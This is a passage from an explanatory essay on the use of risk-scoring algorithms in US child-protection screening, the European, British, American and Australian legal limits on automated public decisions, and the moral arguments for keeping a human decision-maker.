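# Why high-stakes public decisions are not left to algorithms, and what human-AI collaboration requires

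## How a risk score enters a child protection decision

A high-stakes public decision is one made by a public body that can seriously harm a person and is hard to reverse. Examples include taking a child into foster care, stopping the benefit that a household lives on, deporting an immigrant, and holding a defendant in jail before trial. Public agencies use algorithms in all of these areas, usually as decision support, where a system gives information or advice and a person decides. Under full automation, a system's output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case.

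Child protection offers the best field evidence on decision support. American agencies receive about four million calls a year alleging abuse or neglect, and those calls concern roughly a tenth of the country's children (Grimon and Mills, 2026, *Better Together?*). The agencies do not have the staff to visit every family, so they screen each report in, which sends an investigator to the home, or screen it out, which closes it without an investigation. A few agencies now give the people who screen reports a risk score, usually from 1 to 20, that reflects how likely a child is to enter foster care.

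### From the hotline to the court

The process varies from place to place. In Larimer County, Colorado, where Grimon and Mills ran a randomized trial of a risk score, about three-fourths of reports come from school staff, police, medical workers and others legally required to report any suspicion. A hotline worker writes down the allegation. For every report, Colorado counties must immediately assess the alleged abuse and the appropriate response, according to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Making and Screening Reports of Child Abuse and Neglect*. In a Colorado county described in *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a supervisor can send an investigator straight away if a child seems to be in immediate danger.

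A screening team of child protection staff reviews most reports the next weekday morning. (Colorado calls it a RED team, for "review, evaluate, direct".) Three or four teams meet each morning in Larimer County. One member looks up the family's child welfare history, court contacts and other records while another takes notes in a shared document. Zytek and colleagues found that a team spent five to ten minutes on each case, mostly establishing the facts, with only a minute or two of discussion before the decision. The Larimer teams talk until everyone agrees. In nearby Douglas County, the supervisor on the team approves the decision, and a second supervisor must review any decision to screen out a child under six, according to *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019).

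Larimer's teams screened in about 30 percent of reports during the trial. The national figure for 2024 was 47.1 percent, according to federal statistics quoted in *When Help Comes Home, Part 4* (Project Milk Carton, 2026). When a team screens out a report, the family may be offered voluntary services, but many families never learn that anyone reported them.

When the team screens a report in, an investigator visits the home and speaks with the alleged victims, the alleged perpetrators and the person who called. The investigator has 60 days to complete forms on the child's safety and future risk, and decides whether the evidence supports the allegation. The investigator can also recommend services or, in extreme situations, the child's removal. Removal involves a court, and few cases get that far. Two percent of the children in the Larimer trial entered foster care while it ran.

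Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate allegations of abuse, including physical and sexual abuse (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Counties can decide whether to investigate reports that a child is at risk of harm, which are classed as general protective services. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, uses its tool on this second category. Call screeners and their supervisors make more than 80 of these screening decisions a day.

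All three counties use the score only at the screening stage. Douglas County debated showing it to investigators, who might otherwise wonder why a mild allegation had reached them, but decided against it because the number could interfere with their clinical judgment. When Matthew Trail of the University of Bonn studied how such models might affect legal decisions, no lawyer or judge was using them in arguments or rulings.

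### How past records become a number

A predictive risk model is a statistical model that uses past records to estimate how likely a future event is for a given person. In child protection screening, that event is usually the child's removal from home within two years. Developers' reasons for choosing that event, and the drawbacks of the choice, need separate discussion.

The Douglas County model shows the procedure most fully. Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in Auckland assembled 221,519 records from the Denver area and Larimer County, covering reports made between January 2015 and September 2016. Each record described one child on one report, using what the state's databases contained on the date of the report, such as the ages of everyone in the household, the number of earlier reports in the last 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, past foster placements, and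 participation in benefit programs. Because the reports were old, the developers could also add whether the child had left home within 24 months. They dropped 41 predictors related to race, which left 460, then fitted the model on about 70 percent of the records and tested it on the rest.

The method was logistic regression. If x₁ to xₖ are the facts about a child and b₀ to bₖ are numerical weights, the estimated probability of removal is

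p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)).

Fitting the model means finding weights that give high values of p to the children who were removed and low values to the others. The developers used the lasso, a version that caps the total size of the weights and so forces many of them to zero. A more complex method, XGBoost, did somewhat better on the test records, but the team preferred the lasso because it was easier to deploy and interpret. The procedure does not identify causes, so a large weight on earlier reports means only that, in the old records, children with more of these reports were removed more often.

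The Larimer model used the same method on about 500,000 records from across the state from 2010 to 2014. Grimon and Mills report its accuracy as an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76. This means that if one child who was later removed and one who was not are picked at random, the model ranks the removed child higher 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The ranking is informative, but it is far from a certain prediction of what will happen to a particular child.

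The probabilities then become scores. In the Douglas County version, the developers ranked the children in their data by estimated risk and divided the ranking into 20 equal bands. The lowest 5 percent score 1 and the highest 5 percent score 20. A score is therefore a rank within a reference population, here greater Denver. Douglas County is richer than its neighbors, so it has more low scores. Each child on a report gets a score, and the highest one becomes the household's score.

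Risk rises unevenly across the equal bands. On the scale that Larimer staff saw, the estimated chance of removal within two years was under 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. Someone who reads 15 out of 20 as a 75 percent chance overestimates it by a factor of more than five. Even at the top score, the model estimates that slightly more than half of the children will not be removed in that time.

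The Larimer model's score does not take the current allegation into account, because the text of a new report never reaches the servers where the model runs. The score summarizes only the family's history and basic facts such as age. A child with no history can therefore score low despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate anyway. A child with a long history can score as high as 20 on a report that does not describe abuse or neglect in the legal sense and should not lead to an investigation. Grimon and Mills note that workers trained on examples of both kinds before the trial began.

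### What the screening team knows

The Colorado General Assembly's guide *RED Team* describes a screening team of three to five county staff, including at least one supervisor. One member facilitates, one reads the report aloud and one takes notes. The team must decide what the alleged abuse or neglect is, whether it meets the criteria for a response, and how fast the caseworker should go out. Membership changes daily. Douglas County draws its teams from about 30 front-line staff and 10 supervisors and managers, and roughly 170 people took part in Larimer County's teams during the trial. The meetings took more than 6,000 staff hours a month statewide, according to a 2023 rule-making document filed with the Colorado Secretary of State in support of a rule that would give counties more flexibility.

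The teams reviewing allegations know casework well enough to judge whether a mother's decision to move out protects her children, or whether a caller's account fits what an earlier investigation found. They know less about the score, which in Larimer County the supervisor usually looks up after the reader finishes the allegation. Everyone has been told what the model predicts and what kinds of records it uses, but nobody is told why a particular child scored high or low. The county publishes the full list of candidate inputs but, under an agreement with the developers, does not disclose which ones the final model uses. The screen also shows the probability of removal in a corner, but the teams' notes suggest they discussed only the 1 to 20 score.

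Child welfare screeners tend to have little statistical training. Zytek and colleagues rate their technical expertise as "little to none", and Douglas County's training was a single three-hour session, much of it on policy and practice. Allegheny's screeners seem to have known even less. In its review of the research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes interviews from 2022 in which screeners did not know what data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some had begun rerunning it with slightly altered details to see what changed the score.

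### How much the machine decides

Zytek and colleagues distinguish four degrees of automation, from highest to lowest. In the first, the machine decides with no human involvement; their example is a self-driving car that never needs a driver. In the second, the machine decides and people monitor it. In the third, the machine suggests a decision and a person makes it, as when software flags posts that may break a website's rules. In the fourth, people decide, and the machine's output is one of several inputs they consider. Zytek and colleagues put child welfare screening in this fourth group.

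In the Colorado counties, a risk score is background information and doesn't oblige anyone to do anything, although Douglas County managers did plan to review reports with high scores that a team wanted to screen out. That description fits Allegheny County less well. As of April 2024, a score of 18 to 20 in a household with a child under 16 put the report under a "high-risk protocol", and the software preset the decision to screen in. If the score was 1 to 12 and every child was aged seven or older, the software preset the decision to screen out. Supervisors can override the preset choice and regularly do, but a choice they must act to change is closer to a suggested decision than to background information. The county says the tool supports human judgment, which could describe either.

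### Two kinds of error

A false positive in screening is an investigation of a family where there is no abuse or neglect. Zytek and colleagues list its consequences as long-lasting distress for parents and children and damage to the parents' finances, careers and social standing. A false negative is a case of abuse that the team screens out, so the child goes on suffering and, in extreme cases, dies.

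False positives and false negatives are both hard to count. Nationally, about one child in six in the reports that agencies accept is found to be a victim, according to federal figures quoted by Project Milk Carton. The other five are not all false positives, because investigators can miss abuse and some agencies handle many reports without making a finding. False negatives are even harder to count because nobody visits the family. They come to light when someone reports the child again or the child is badly hurt. Grimon and Mills calculate from California data that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had an earlier report that the agency did not investigate.

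Staff working without an algorithm make both errors, investigating low-risk reports and closing high-risk ones. Vaithianathan and colleagues retrospectively scored old Douglas County reports and found that staff had screened in 46 percent of the children with a score of 1, of whom only 0.3 percent entered care within two years. Staff had screened out more than 40 percent of the children scoring 20, and 27 percent of those screened out were reported again and entered care. These figures come from the developers of the score and measure staff decisions against it. The county will have had no legal ground to investigate some of the high-scoring reports, but a 27 percent rate of later removal is hard to explain by legal thresholds alone.

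### Where agencies use these tools

Allegheny County was first, launching the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The county's current public page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes it as in operation. The page says the score estimates the likelihood of "harm" within two years, which is less precise than what the model calculates, the probability that a judge will order the child's removal. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) recounts that the Justice Department was reportedly scrutinizing the tool in 2023, after the Associated Press had raised questions about bias and transparency. The county responded that the evidence pointed to smaller racial disparities in screening, a result Rittenhouse (2026) reports.

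In Colorado, Douglas County brought its tool into screening in February 2019. Larimer County made its score available for all reports when the trial ended in March 2022, and Arapahoe County also has a tool. *Recognize* (Brodsky, 2026), a report that argues for wider adoption, listed all three as users in June 2026, along with Idaho and Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Idaho's statewide system covers intake and the supervision of investigations. In December 2025, StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* described it as a pilot due to start the following month. Los Angeles County often appears on the same lists, but its model helps supervisors oversee investigations that are already open. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) dates that model to August 2021.

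Oregon's screening tool estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home or become part of a future investigation, as Oregon DHS explained at the time. The state dropped the tool in 2022, which Grimon and Mills cite as an example of how worries about embedded bias hold back the use of such tools. StateScoop still listed Oregon as a user in late 2025, but the listing is either out of date or refers to another model. The ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) mentions other jurisdictions that had abandoned early attempts.

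Most American child welfare agencies still assess risk with manual checklists, according to the Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026). The Administration, the federal body that funds much of state child welfare work, wants to change that. In August 2026 it awarded $6 million for three-year pilots in eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation (OFA Peer TA, *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*, 2026). Some of the pilots will use models to triage hotline calls. The Administration's head, Alex Adams, said all of them "focus on decision support, not decision making" (StateScoop, *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*). Work was due to begin on September 30.

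## Checking whether the law allows a decision without a person

An agency that wants a score to take effect without anyone deciding the case has to answer four legal questions: whether the decision is based solely on automated processing, whether it has legal or similarly serious effects, whether a statute permits it, and, if so, which safeguards follow. These questions come from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The GDPR does not bind an American county, but it defines the problem more precisely than American law does, and the EU's highest court has applied Article 22 to a score.

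### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated this right as a prohibition, which an organization can breach even if nobody invokes the right.

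SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it unfavorable information about her. When she asked what her score was based on, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

On that view, OQ could not have gotten a full explanation from anyone. The lender had made the only decision, but SCHUFA alone had the information needed to explain it. The CJEU closed this gap by holding that producing the score was itself a decision, provided the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, points out that the ruling depends heavily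 on that finding. A score that lenders often disregarded might not count as a decision.

It is uncertain how far the court's reasoning applies to child protection. The court was worried about a split between two organizations, which doesn't exist when an agency runs its own model. But the same split can exist between an agency and its supplier. Larimer County's agreement with its developers prevents it from disclosing which inputs the final model uses, so a family there would face much the same problem as OQ.

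The second question, about effects, is easier. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, gives allocating welfare benefits or housing as an example of a legal effect. Opening an investigation does not change anyone's legal status, but it sends an official into a home to question children and can lead to court, which seems significant enough. Screening a report out can be just as serious for a child who is being abused, so an agency that automated only the closure of low-scoring reports would still have to comply with Article 22.

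### What a statute would have to contain

Article 22 allows three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorizes it. Only the third can apply here, because a family under suspicion has no contract with the agency and a parent who fears losing a child can hardly consent freely.

A general power to protect children would probably not be enough, because the authorizing law must itself lay down suitable safeguards. According to the CJEU, these safeguards must require the agency to use appropriate statistical methods, minimize and correct errors, secure the data and prevent discriminatory effects. They must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the decision. Separate GDPR articles add rights to notice and to meaningful information about the logic involved.

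The GDPR's preamble also says that such a measure "should not concern a child". The preamble guides interpretation but is not binding, so this is not a ban. A legislature that wanted to automate child protection screening would still need a good reason to depart from it.

In Europe, an agency could satisfy Article 22 and still lose a legal challenge on grounds outside data protection law. In *Protecting Children from Maltreatment with the Help of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast Lappalainen describes tools that the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe and the Swedish municipality of Norrtälje developed to identify children at risk. She argues that predictive models can violate the right to respect for family life and the ban on discrimination. They can also put the state in breach of its duty to protect children if they miss a child in serious danger.

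### Britain's looser rule and the child protection file

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on February 5, 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

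For most personal data, a public body may now fully automate a significant decision if it needs to do so for a task in the public interest. The person affected keeps the rights to human intervention, to comment and to contest the result. Shoosmiths notes that the old rule gave organizations a reason to involve a person before the decision, since that kept them outside Article 22. The new rule largely removes that reason, so human involvement can shift mainly to reviewing decisions after they have taken effect. Later review may be tolerable for a late benefit payment, but it is much less useful to a family that an investigator has already visited.

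The Act also defines "solely automated" more sharply, as a decision taken with "no meaningful human involvement", and organizations must consider how far profiling produced the result. Under draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, designing the system does not count as involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Ministers can specify what counts, so the definition could change without a new Act.

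The old restriction still applies to "special category" data, which covers health, ethnicity, religion, sex life and sexual orientation, among other things. Child protection files contain a lot of this data, which may include a child's injuries, a mother's depression or a father's addiction treatment. If an automated decision relies even partly on such data, the agency needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest. In the second case, the decision must also be necessary for a contract or have a basis in law.

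British law recognizes safeguarding children as a substantial public interest, so the exception restricts automated decisions but does not ban them completely. A council would find it harder to identify a law that requires or authorizes the decision.

Ages, household size, the number of earlier reports and criminal records are not special category data, although criminal records have rules of their own. If a council's model used only these, it might come under the looser rule. But other inputs can reveal health indirectly, as receipt of a disability benefit does. The council would also be making automation easier to justify by withholding from the model medical evidence that any competent caseworker would want to see.

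### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by their intended purpose. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. A separate article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

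The AI Act does not generally ban automated public decisions, and its Article 14 does not require a person to decide each case. An agency could in principle run a fully automated system under competent supervision and comply with Article 14, but still break Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 14 does not yet apply, either. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but in July the EU adopted an amending regulation. The official text on EUR-Lex moves the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits, law enforcement and migration. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the changes. The EU's stated reason for the delay is that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Systems in use before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly,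 but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such changes.

It is also unclear whether a child protection screening tool would be high-risk. The list in Annex III is exhaustive and does not name child protection. The closest entry for a social services department covers eligibility for essential public benefits and services, but an investigation is not a service that a family applies for. Another entry covers tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a crime victim, but only when law enforcement bodies or others acting on their behalf use them. AEQUITAS, a European project on fairness in AI, assessed a hospital tool for spotting child neglect and concluded that it did not directly affect people in the listed areas (AEQUITAS's *Introduction and background*).

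There is also a case for treating a screening score as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat software that flags benefit claims for a fraud investigator as high-risk, even though a person decides whether there was fraud, because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny. A screening score does much the same thing. The guidelines also describe police tools for assessing domestic violence risk as a classic high-risk case. If screening scores were not classed as high-risk, a risk score could be high-risk when police use it but unregulated when social services use it, a difference that is hard to justify on grounds of risk.

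Under the draft, adding a person does not change a system's classification. Some listed systems can be exempt from the high-risk rules if they perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile individuals, including those that give people risk scores.

### American law: strong at removal, weak at screening

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The main constitutional limit is due process, which applies when the government deprives someone of liberty or property, including benefits they are entitled to. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments. The decision-maker had to be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and give reasons.

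Six years later, *Mathews v. Eldridge* set out how courts decide what procedure due process requires. They weigh what the person stands to lose against the government's interest, including cost, and consider how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would help. The Court applied that test to disability benefits and let the government stop them before a hearing. A cheap, accurate automated system with a quick appeal might therefore satisfy due process for some benefits.

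Families have stronger protection. Illinois once presumed that unmarried fathers were unfit, so when a mother died, her children became wards of the state without any inquiry into the father's fitness. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Stanley v. Illinois* (1972), writing that "procedure by presumption is always cheaper and easier than individualized determination." A risk score is more refined than the Illinois rule, but using one still means judging a parent by what happened in other families. A court is very unlikely to let the state remove a child on the basis of a score alone.

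Screening comes much earlier, and nobody loses custody when a team sends out an investigator. The Supreme Court held in *Hannah v. Larche* (1960) that bodies that only investigate need not offer the protections of a trial. Due process is therefore a strong barrier to automated removal but a weak one to automated screening, the stage at which agencies use these scores.

A court can also reject a formula because it is badly made. Idaho used one to set Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court ruled that the formula rested on unreliable data and was arbitrary enough to violate due process. The court did not require a person to set each budget. A state could respond by building a better formula, so the case gives only limited support to anyone who objects to automation itself.

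Federal agencies must also follow M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. AI counts as high-impact under the memorandum when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies using such systems must test them before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. The memorandum does not cover state and county governments, so it does not apply to a county screening team, even one that spends federal money.

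State laws vary. Since 2023, Connecticut has required its state agencies to inventory their AI systems and check them for unlawful discrimination. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as first passed, went further. It covered decisions about essential government services and would have given people an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers then postponed its start from February to June 2026. It is also debatable whether a county agency is enough like a business to be a "deployer" under that version, so a Colorado county should check the text in force before relying on the act or ruling it out.

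### When the legal test rules out the score

A child welfare statute can block automation without mentioning algorithms. The Larimer County trial compared decisions made with and without the score, but Grimon and Mills could not add a third group in which decisions were based on the score alone, because state law makes an investigation depend on what the caller alleges. The team has to decide whether the alleged facts, if true, would meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. The model estimates the chance that the child will be removed from home and does not use the allegation as an input.

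If the county had followed the score automatically, it would have broken the law by investigating some families without legal grounds and closing some reports that it had to investigate. Pennsylvania law also requires allegations of abuse to be investigated, so a county there could not legally close those reports because of a low score.

Greater accuracy would not solve this, because even a perfect prediction of removal is not the decision the statute assigns to the team. Giving the model the text of the allegation would bring it closer to that decision, but it would still be predicting removal. A language model used to apply the legal definition to each report would at least have the right task. But there would be a different obstacle, because Colorado's procedure gives the decision to a group of county staff.

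Australian law has examples of both obstacles. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel interest on his tax debt. The majority held that the tax office had made no decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Parliament can change that by statute, and Australia's social security law allows officials to arrange for computer programs to make decisions.

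That permission did not make Robodebt lawful. Australia used the scheme from 2015 to claim back welfare payments. Entitlement depended on what a person had earned in each two-week period, but the software took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year, which created false debts for people with irregular work. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was not valid. As in Colorado, the calculation did not measure what the legal test required. An agency should compare the two first, since this requires only the statute and a description of what the model predicts.

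### A caseworker who follows every score

Suppose a caseworker has full authority to depart from the score and in a whole year never does. Has a person decided those cases?

Under European regulators' guidelines, which Shoosmiths quotes, human involvement must be more than "a token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. This caseworker has the authority. But her perfect agreement with the algorithm could mean that she read every file and independently reached the same answer, or that she approved its results without checking them, so a privacy regulator would need to see how she worked.

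An Austrian ruling gives some idea of what would count in the agency's favor. The court considered whether advisers were trained to make independent assessments, whether staff routinely scrutinized the results, kept records and discussed outcomes with the people concerned, and whether there was independent review. An agency with none of this would have little evidence, beyond an employee's job title, that a person made the decision. The SCHUFA ruling would also count against it, because a score that settles "almost all" cases can itself be the decision. The SCHUFA court did not say what percentage counts as "almost all". Allegheny County's preset choices, which supervisors regularly override, would be easier to defend than presets that supervisors never override.

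In Britain, the outcome on the same facts would depend on whether her involvement was meaningful. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organizations apply that standard inconsistently. If her involvement was not meaningful, the decisions would count as solely automated, and any that relied on health data would need the special legal basis. How often she overrode the system would not affect its classification under the AI Act.

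American courts have come closest to this problem in criminal sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a reoffending score but not treat it as the determinative factor. It would be hard to show that a judge who followed every score had broken this rule, since the judge could always cite other reasons. Colorado's screening law gives a better test for the caseworker, because the legal standard and the score sometimes point to opposite decisions. Someone applying the law over a year of ordinary cases would therefore have to disagree with the score sometimes. The caseworker never did, which is good evidence that she was not applying the law.

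### Australia's disability plans

Australia is moving toward setting budgets by calculation in its National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. A 2024 law provides for a new kind of plan, in which an assessor evaluates the person's support needs and a set method turns the assessment into a budget. The chosen assessment tool, I-CAN, relies on an interview with a trained assessor.

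Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 that a computer program would generate the plans and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. The appeals tribunal would no longer be able to change a plan, though it could send the person back for another assessment. At the time, the government planned to start in mid-2026.

A person does the assessment but does not set the budget, and if the report is right, nobody who sees that the amount is too low can correct it. A defender could say that the assessment is where the judgment belongs. A fixed method might also treat people with similar needs more consistently than hundreds of individual planners would. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, though, the calculation would probably count as the decision. Australia has no equivalent of Article 22, so the dispute there is more likely to be about whether the method satisfies the 2024 law and what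 the tribunal can correct.

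## Weighing the moral reasons for a human decision-maker

Britain's Parliament loosened the ban on automated decisions with a single Act, and other legislatures could do the same. Whether they should is a moral question. The demand that "a person must decide" needs to be stated more exactly, because in a loose sense people already take part in every automated decision by choosing what a model predicts, which records it learns from and how an agency uses it. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, therefore takes the demand to mean that a person must exercise judgment after the machine has classified someone. He examined the possible reasons for such a right and found that none of them justifies it in general. The reasons that matter most for public agencies concern individual justice, answerability, conflicts between values, and the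 legitimacy of governing by prediction.

### Judgment on one's own case

Aristotle thought that some matters of human behavior could not be settled rightly in general terms. The resulting demand, which legal philosophers call individual justice, is that officials assess each person on their own circumstances, without generalizing from similar people. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) explains why a statistical model cannot meet this demand. The model gives everyone with the same inputs the same output, based on what happened to earlier people who shared those inputs. Developers can make the groups smaller by adding inputs, but the result is still a judgment about a group. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice.

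The argument depends on three premises: the state owes individual justice to anyone it may seriously harm, individual justice requires openness to facts that nobody listed in advance, and a person can take in such facts while a model cannot. Suppose a mother has four earlier reports against her, all made by a former partner during a custody fight. The model counts four reports, but a caseworker who opens the file can see who made them and discount them.

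But people generalize too. A caseworker alarmed by a bruise on a baby too young to crawl is relying on what such bruises have meant in other babies. Huq points out that seat-belt laws and school vaccine requirements rest on population statistics, and he sees no obvious reason why a prediction about one person should need a different kind of evidence.

He does find a difference when the question is what somebody did. He borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out of the room, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend believes it because she is looking at it. If both are wrong, the owner has no reason for concern, but the friend should have her eyes tested, because her belief was supposed to depend on the screen's actual color.

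Penalties based on evidence like the owner's would not deter anyone, since people would face them whatever they did. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest, so its absence gives the individual no complaint. That seems too hasty, because a parent who has done nothing wrong can reasonably object to a procedure that would have produced the same result however she had behaved. The Larimer County score comes close to being such a procedure, since it is the same whether the caller described a beating or an untidy kitchen.

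This defense works against the scores that counties use now, but less well against software in general. A language model can read the allegation, the case file and a letter from the mother, and can consider facts that no developer listed. The idea of individual justice does not show that a tired supervisor with five or ten minutes per case would do this better.

Binns also warns that people may apply their judgment unevenly, giving individual justice to some and not others. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person looked into it and found the mistake. One remedy is a right of appeal to a human, but Huq expects wealth and education to affect who uses it, and some people with bad claims to win. Colorado's screening teams avoid unequal access by reviewing most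 reports.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Parents who have wrongly lost a child to foster care will want to know why, and will want someone to take responsibility. According to the argument from answerability, the state owes them both. Anyone who exercises serious power over a person must be able to give that person reasons and be open to blame if the reasons are bad. A model's weights are not reasons of this kind, and nobody can discipline or dismiss a model, so a person has to decide.

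Huq disputes the premise about reasons. Police stop people in the street, trial judges rule on objections and the Supreme Court declines appeals, often without explanation. He argues that an automated system also has reasons behind it, which people supplied when they chose its goal and training data. Because those reasons are fixed in code, officials may find them harder to manipulate afterwards than the reasons in a court's judgment.

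But his examples show only that governments often get away with giving no reasons, and the reasons that designers supply in advance are general. The developers of a risk score can defend their decision to count earlier reports. But they have never heard of the family, so unlike a member of the screening team, they cannot say why an investigator should visit it today.

Language models have made written reasons easy to produce, which changes the argument for a human decision-maker. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would sign or revise each draft, and the aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. The claimant would get written reasons and a named official. But five minutes is barely enough to read a transcript, so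 the referee would be vouching for reasons she had not worked out herself. Answerability has to mean that the stated reasons led to the decision and that the person who signs could have decided otherwise.

Responsibility can also rest with someone more senior. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that the right has failed on every count, from accuracy to dignity, and proposes ways to involve people before, after and above the automated process. A county director could answer for all of a system's decisions, much as a minister answers for a department.

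Holding senior officials responsible for an algorithm's mistake is enough only where someone can still correct the mistake. In the Dutch welfare scandal, recounted in *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), the authorities used an algorithm to detect fraud and wrongly accused 30,000 parents. The prime minister and his whole cabinet eventually resigned, but the parents had already been pursued for the money.

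### What a probability leaves open

Child protection agencies try to keep children safe and to keep families together, and these aims can conflict. A model can estimate the probability of an outcome from past records, but the records don't show how much worse it is to miss an abused child than to investigate a blameless family. Someone has to make that judgment before an agency can use the probability to decide what to do.

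Suppose that p is the chance that a child will be seriously harmed without an investigation, and that an investigation would prevent the harm. Suppose also that missing such a case is M times as bad as investigating a family needlessly. Investigating is then the better choice when p × M is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1 / (M + 1). The threshold is 10 percent if M is 9 and 25 percent if M is 3. Two people who agree that a child's risk is 14 percent would therefore disagree about whether to investigate if one sets M at 9 and the other at 3.

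Fairness between groups involves a similar choice. Imagine a model accurate enough that half the children it flags, and none of the others, would later enter care. In a group of 100 children where 20 would enter care, it flags 40, including 20 of the 80 who would have stayed at home, a false alarm rate of 25 percent. In a group of 100 where 10 would enter care, it flags 20, including 10 of the other 90, a rate of 11 percent. A flagged child is equally likely to enter care in either group, but a child who would have stayed at home is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group. Wang and colleagues and Huq both cite proofs that a score cannot in general meet both standards of fairness when the underlying rates differ; the only exception is a perfect predictor.

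Someone who favors automation can accept all this and propose that elected officials choose M once, in public, and let software apply it. At present each screening team in effect chooses its own M every morning without saying so. This objection is serious, and it succeeds for some decisions. In child protection, though, the right weight varies with the case. A visit may harm a family more if the mother is hiding from a violent partner, or if the agency has only just closed an earlier investigation. Officials could write some of these circumstances into a rule, but new ones would keep arising.

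On this point Huq largely agrees with the people he criticizes. He thinks that machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component and will remain so for the foreseeable future. He notes that the most sophisticated proposal for automating legal judgment assumes that the law has a single goal, such as efficiency, which is rarely true of public law. His view of the technology is less convincing than it was in 2020, because a language model can now write a competent discussion of a difficult screening case. The remaining objection concerns authority. A community can vote out the officials who set its child protection policy and argue with the staff who apply it, but it has no such relationship with a model.

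### Whether the state may govern by prediction

Wang, Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base decisions about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely, including the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

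Wang and colleagues start from developers' promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They argue that the public has accepted these systems because of those promises, so a system that breaks them lacks the minimum needed for legitimacy. They identify seven flaws that prevent such systems from keeping the promises and that technical fixes do not remove. They conclude that a new system should count as illegitimate until its developers show otherwise.

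Several of the flaws are easy to see in child protection:

- The model predicts removal from home, which is only a stand-in for abuse.
- Allegheny's data come from people who use public services, so they miss much of what happens in families that can pay for private ones.
- A high risk of removal doesn't show that an investigation would help. (Wang and colleagues compare a student who is likely to leave school because she is moving to another city. A program to prevent dropping out would do little for her.)
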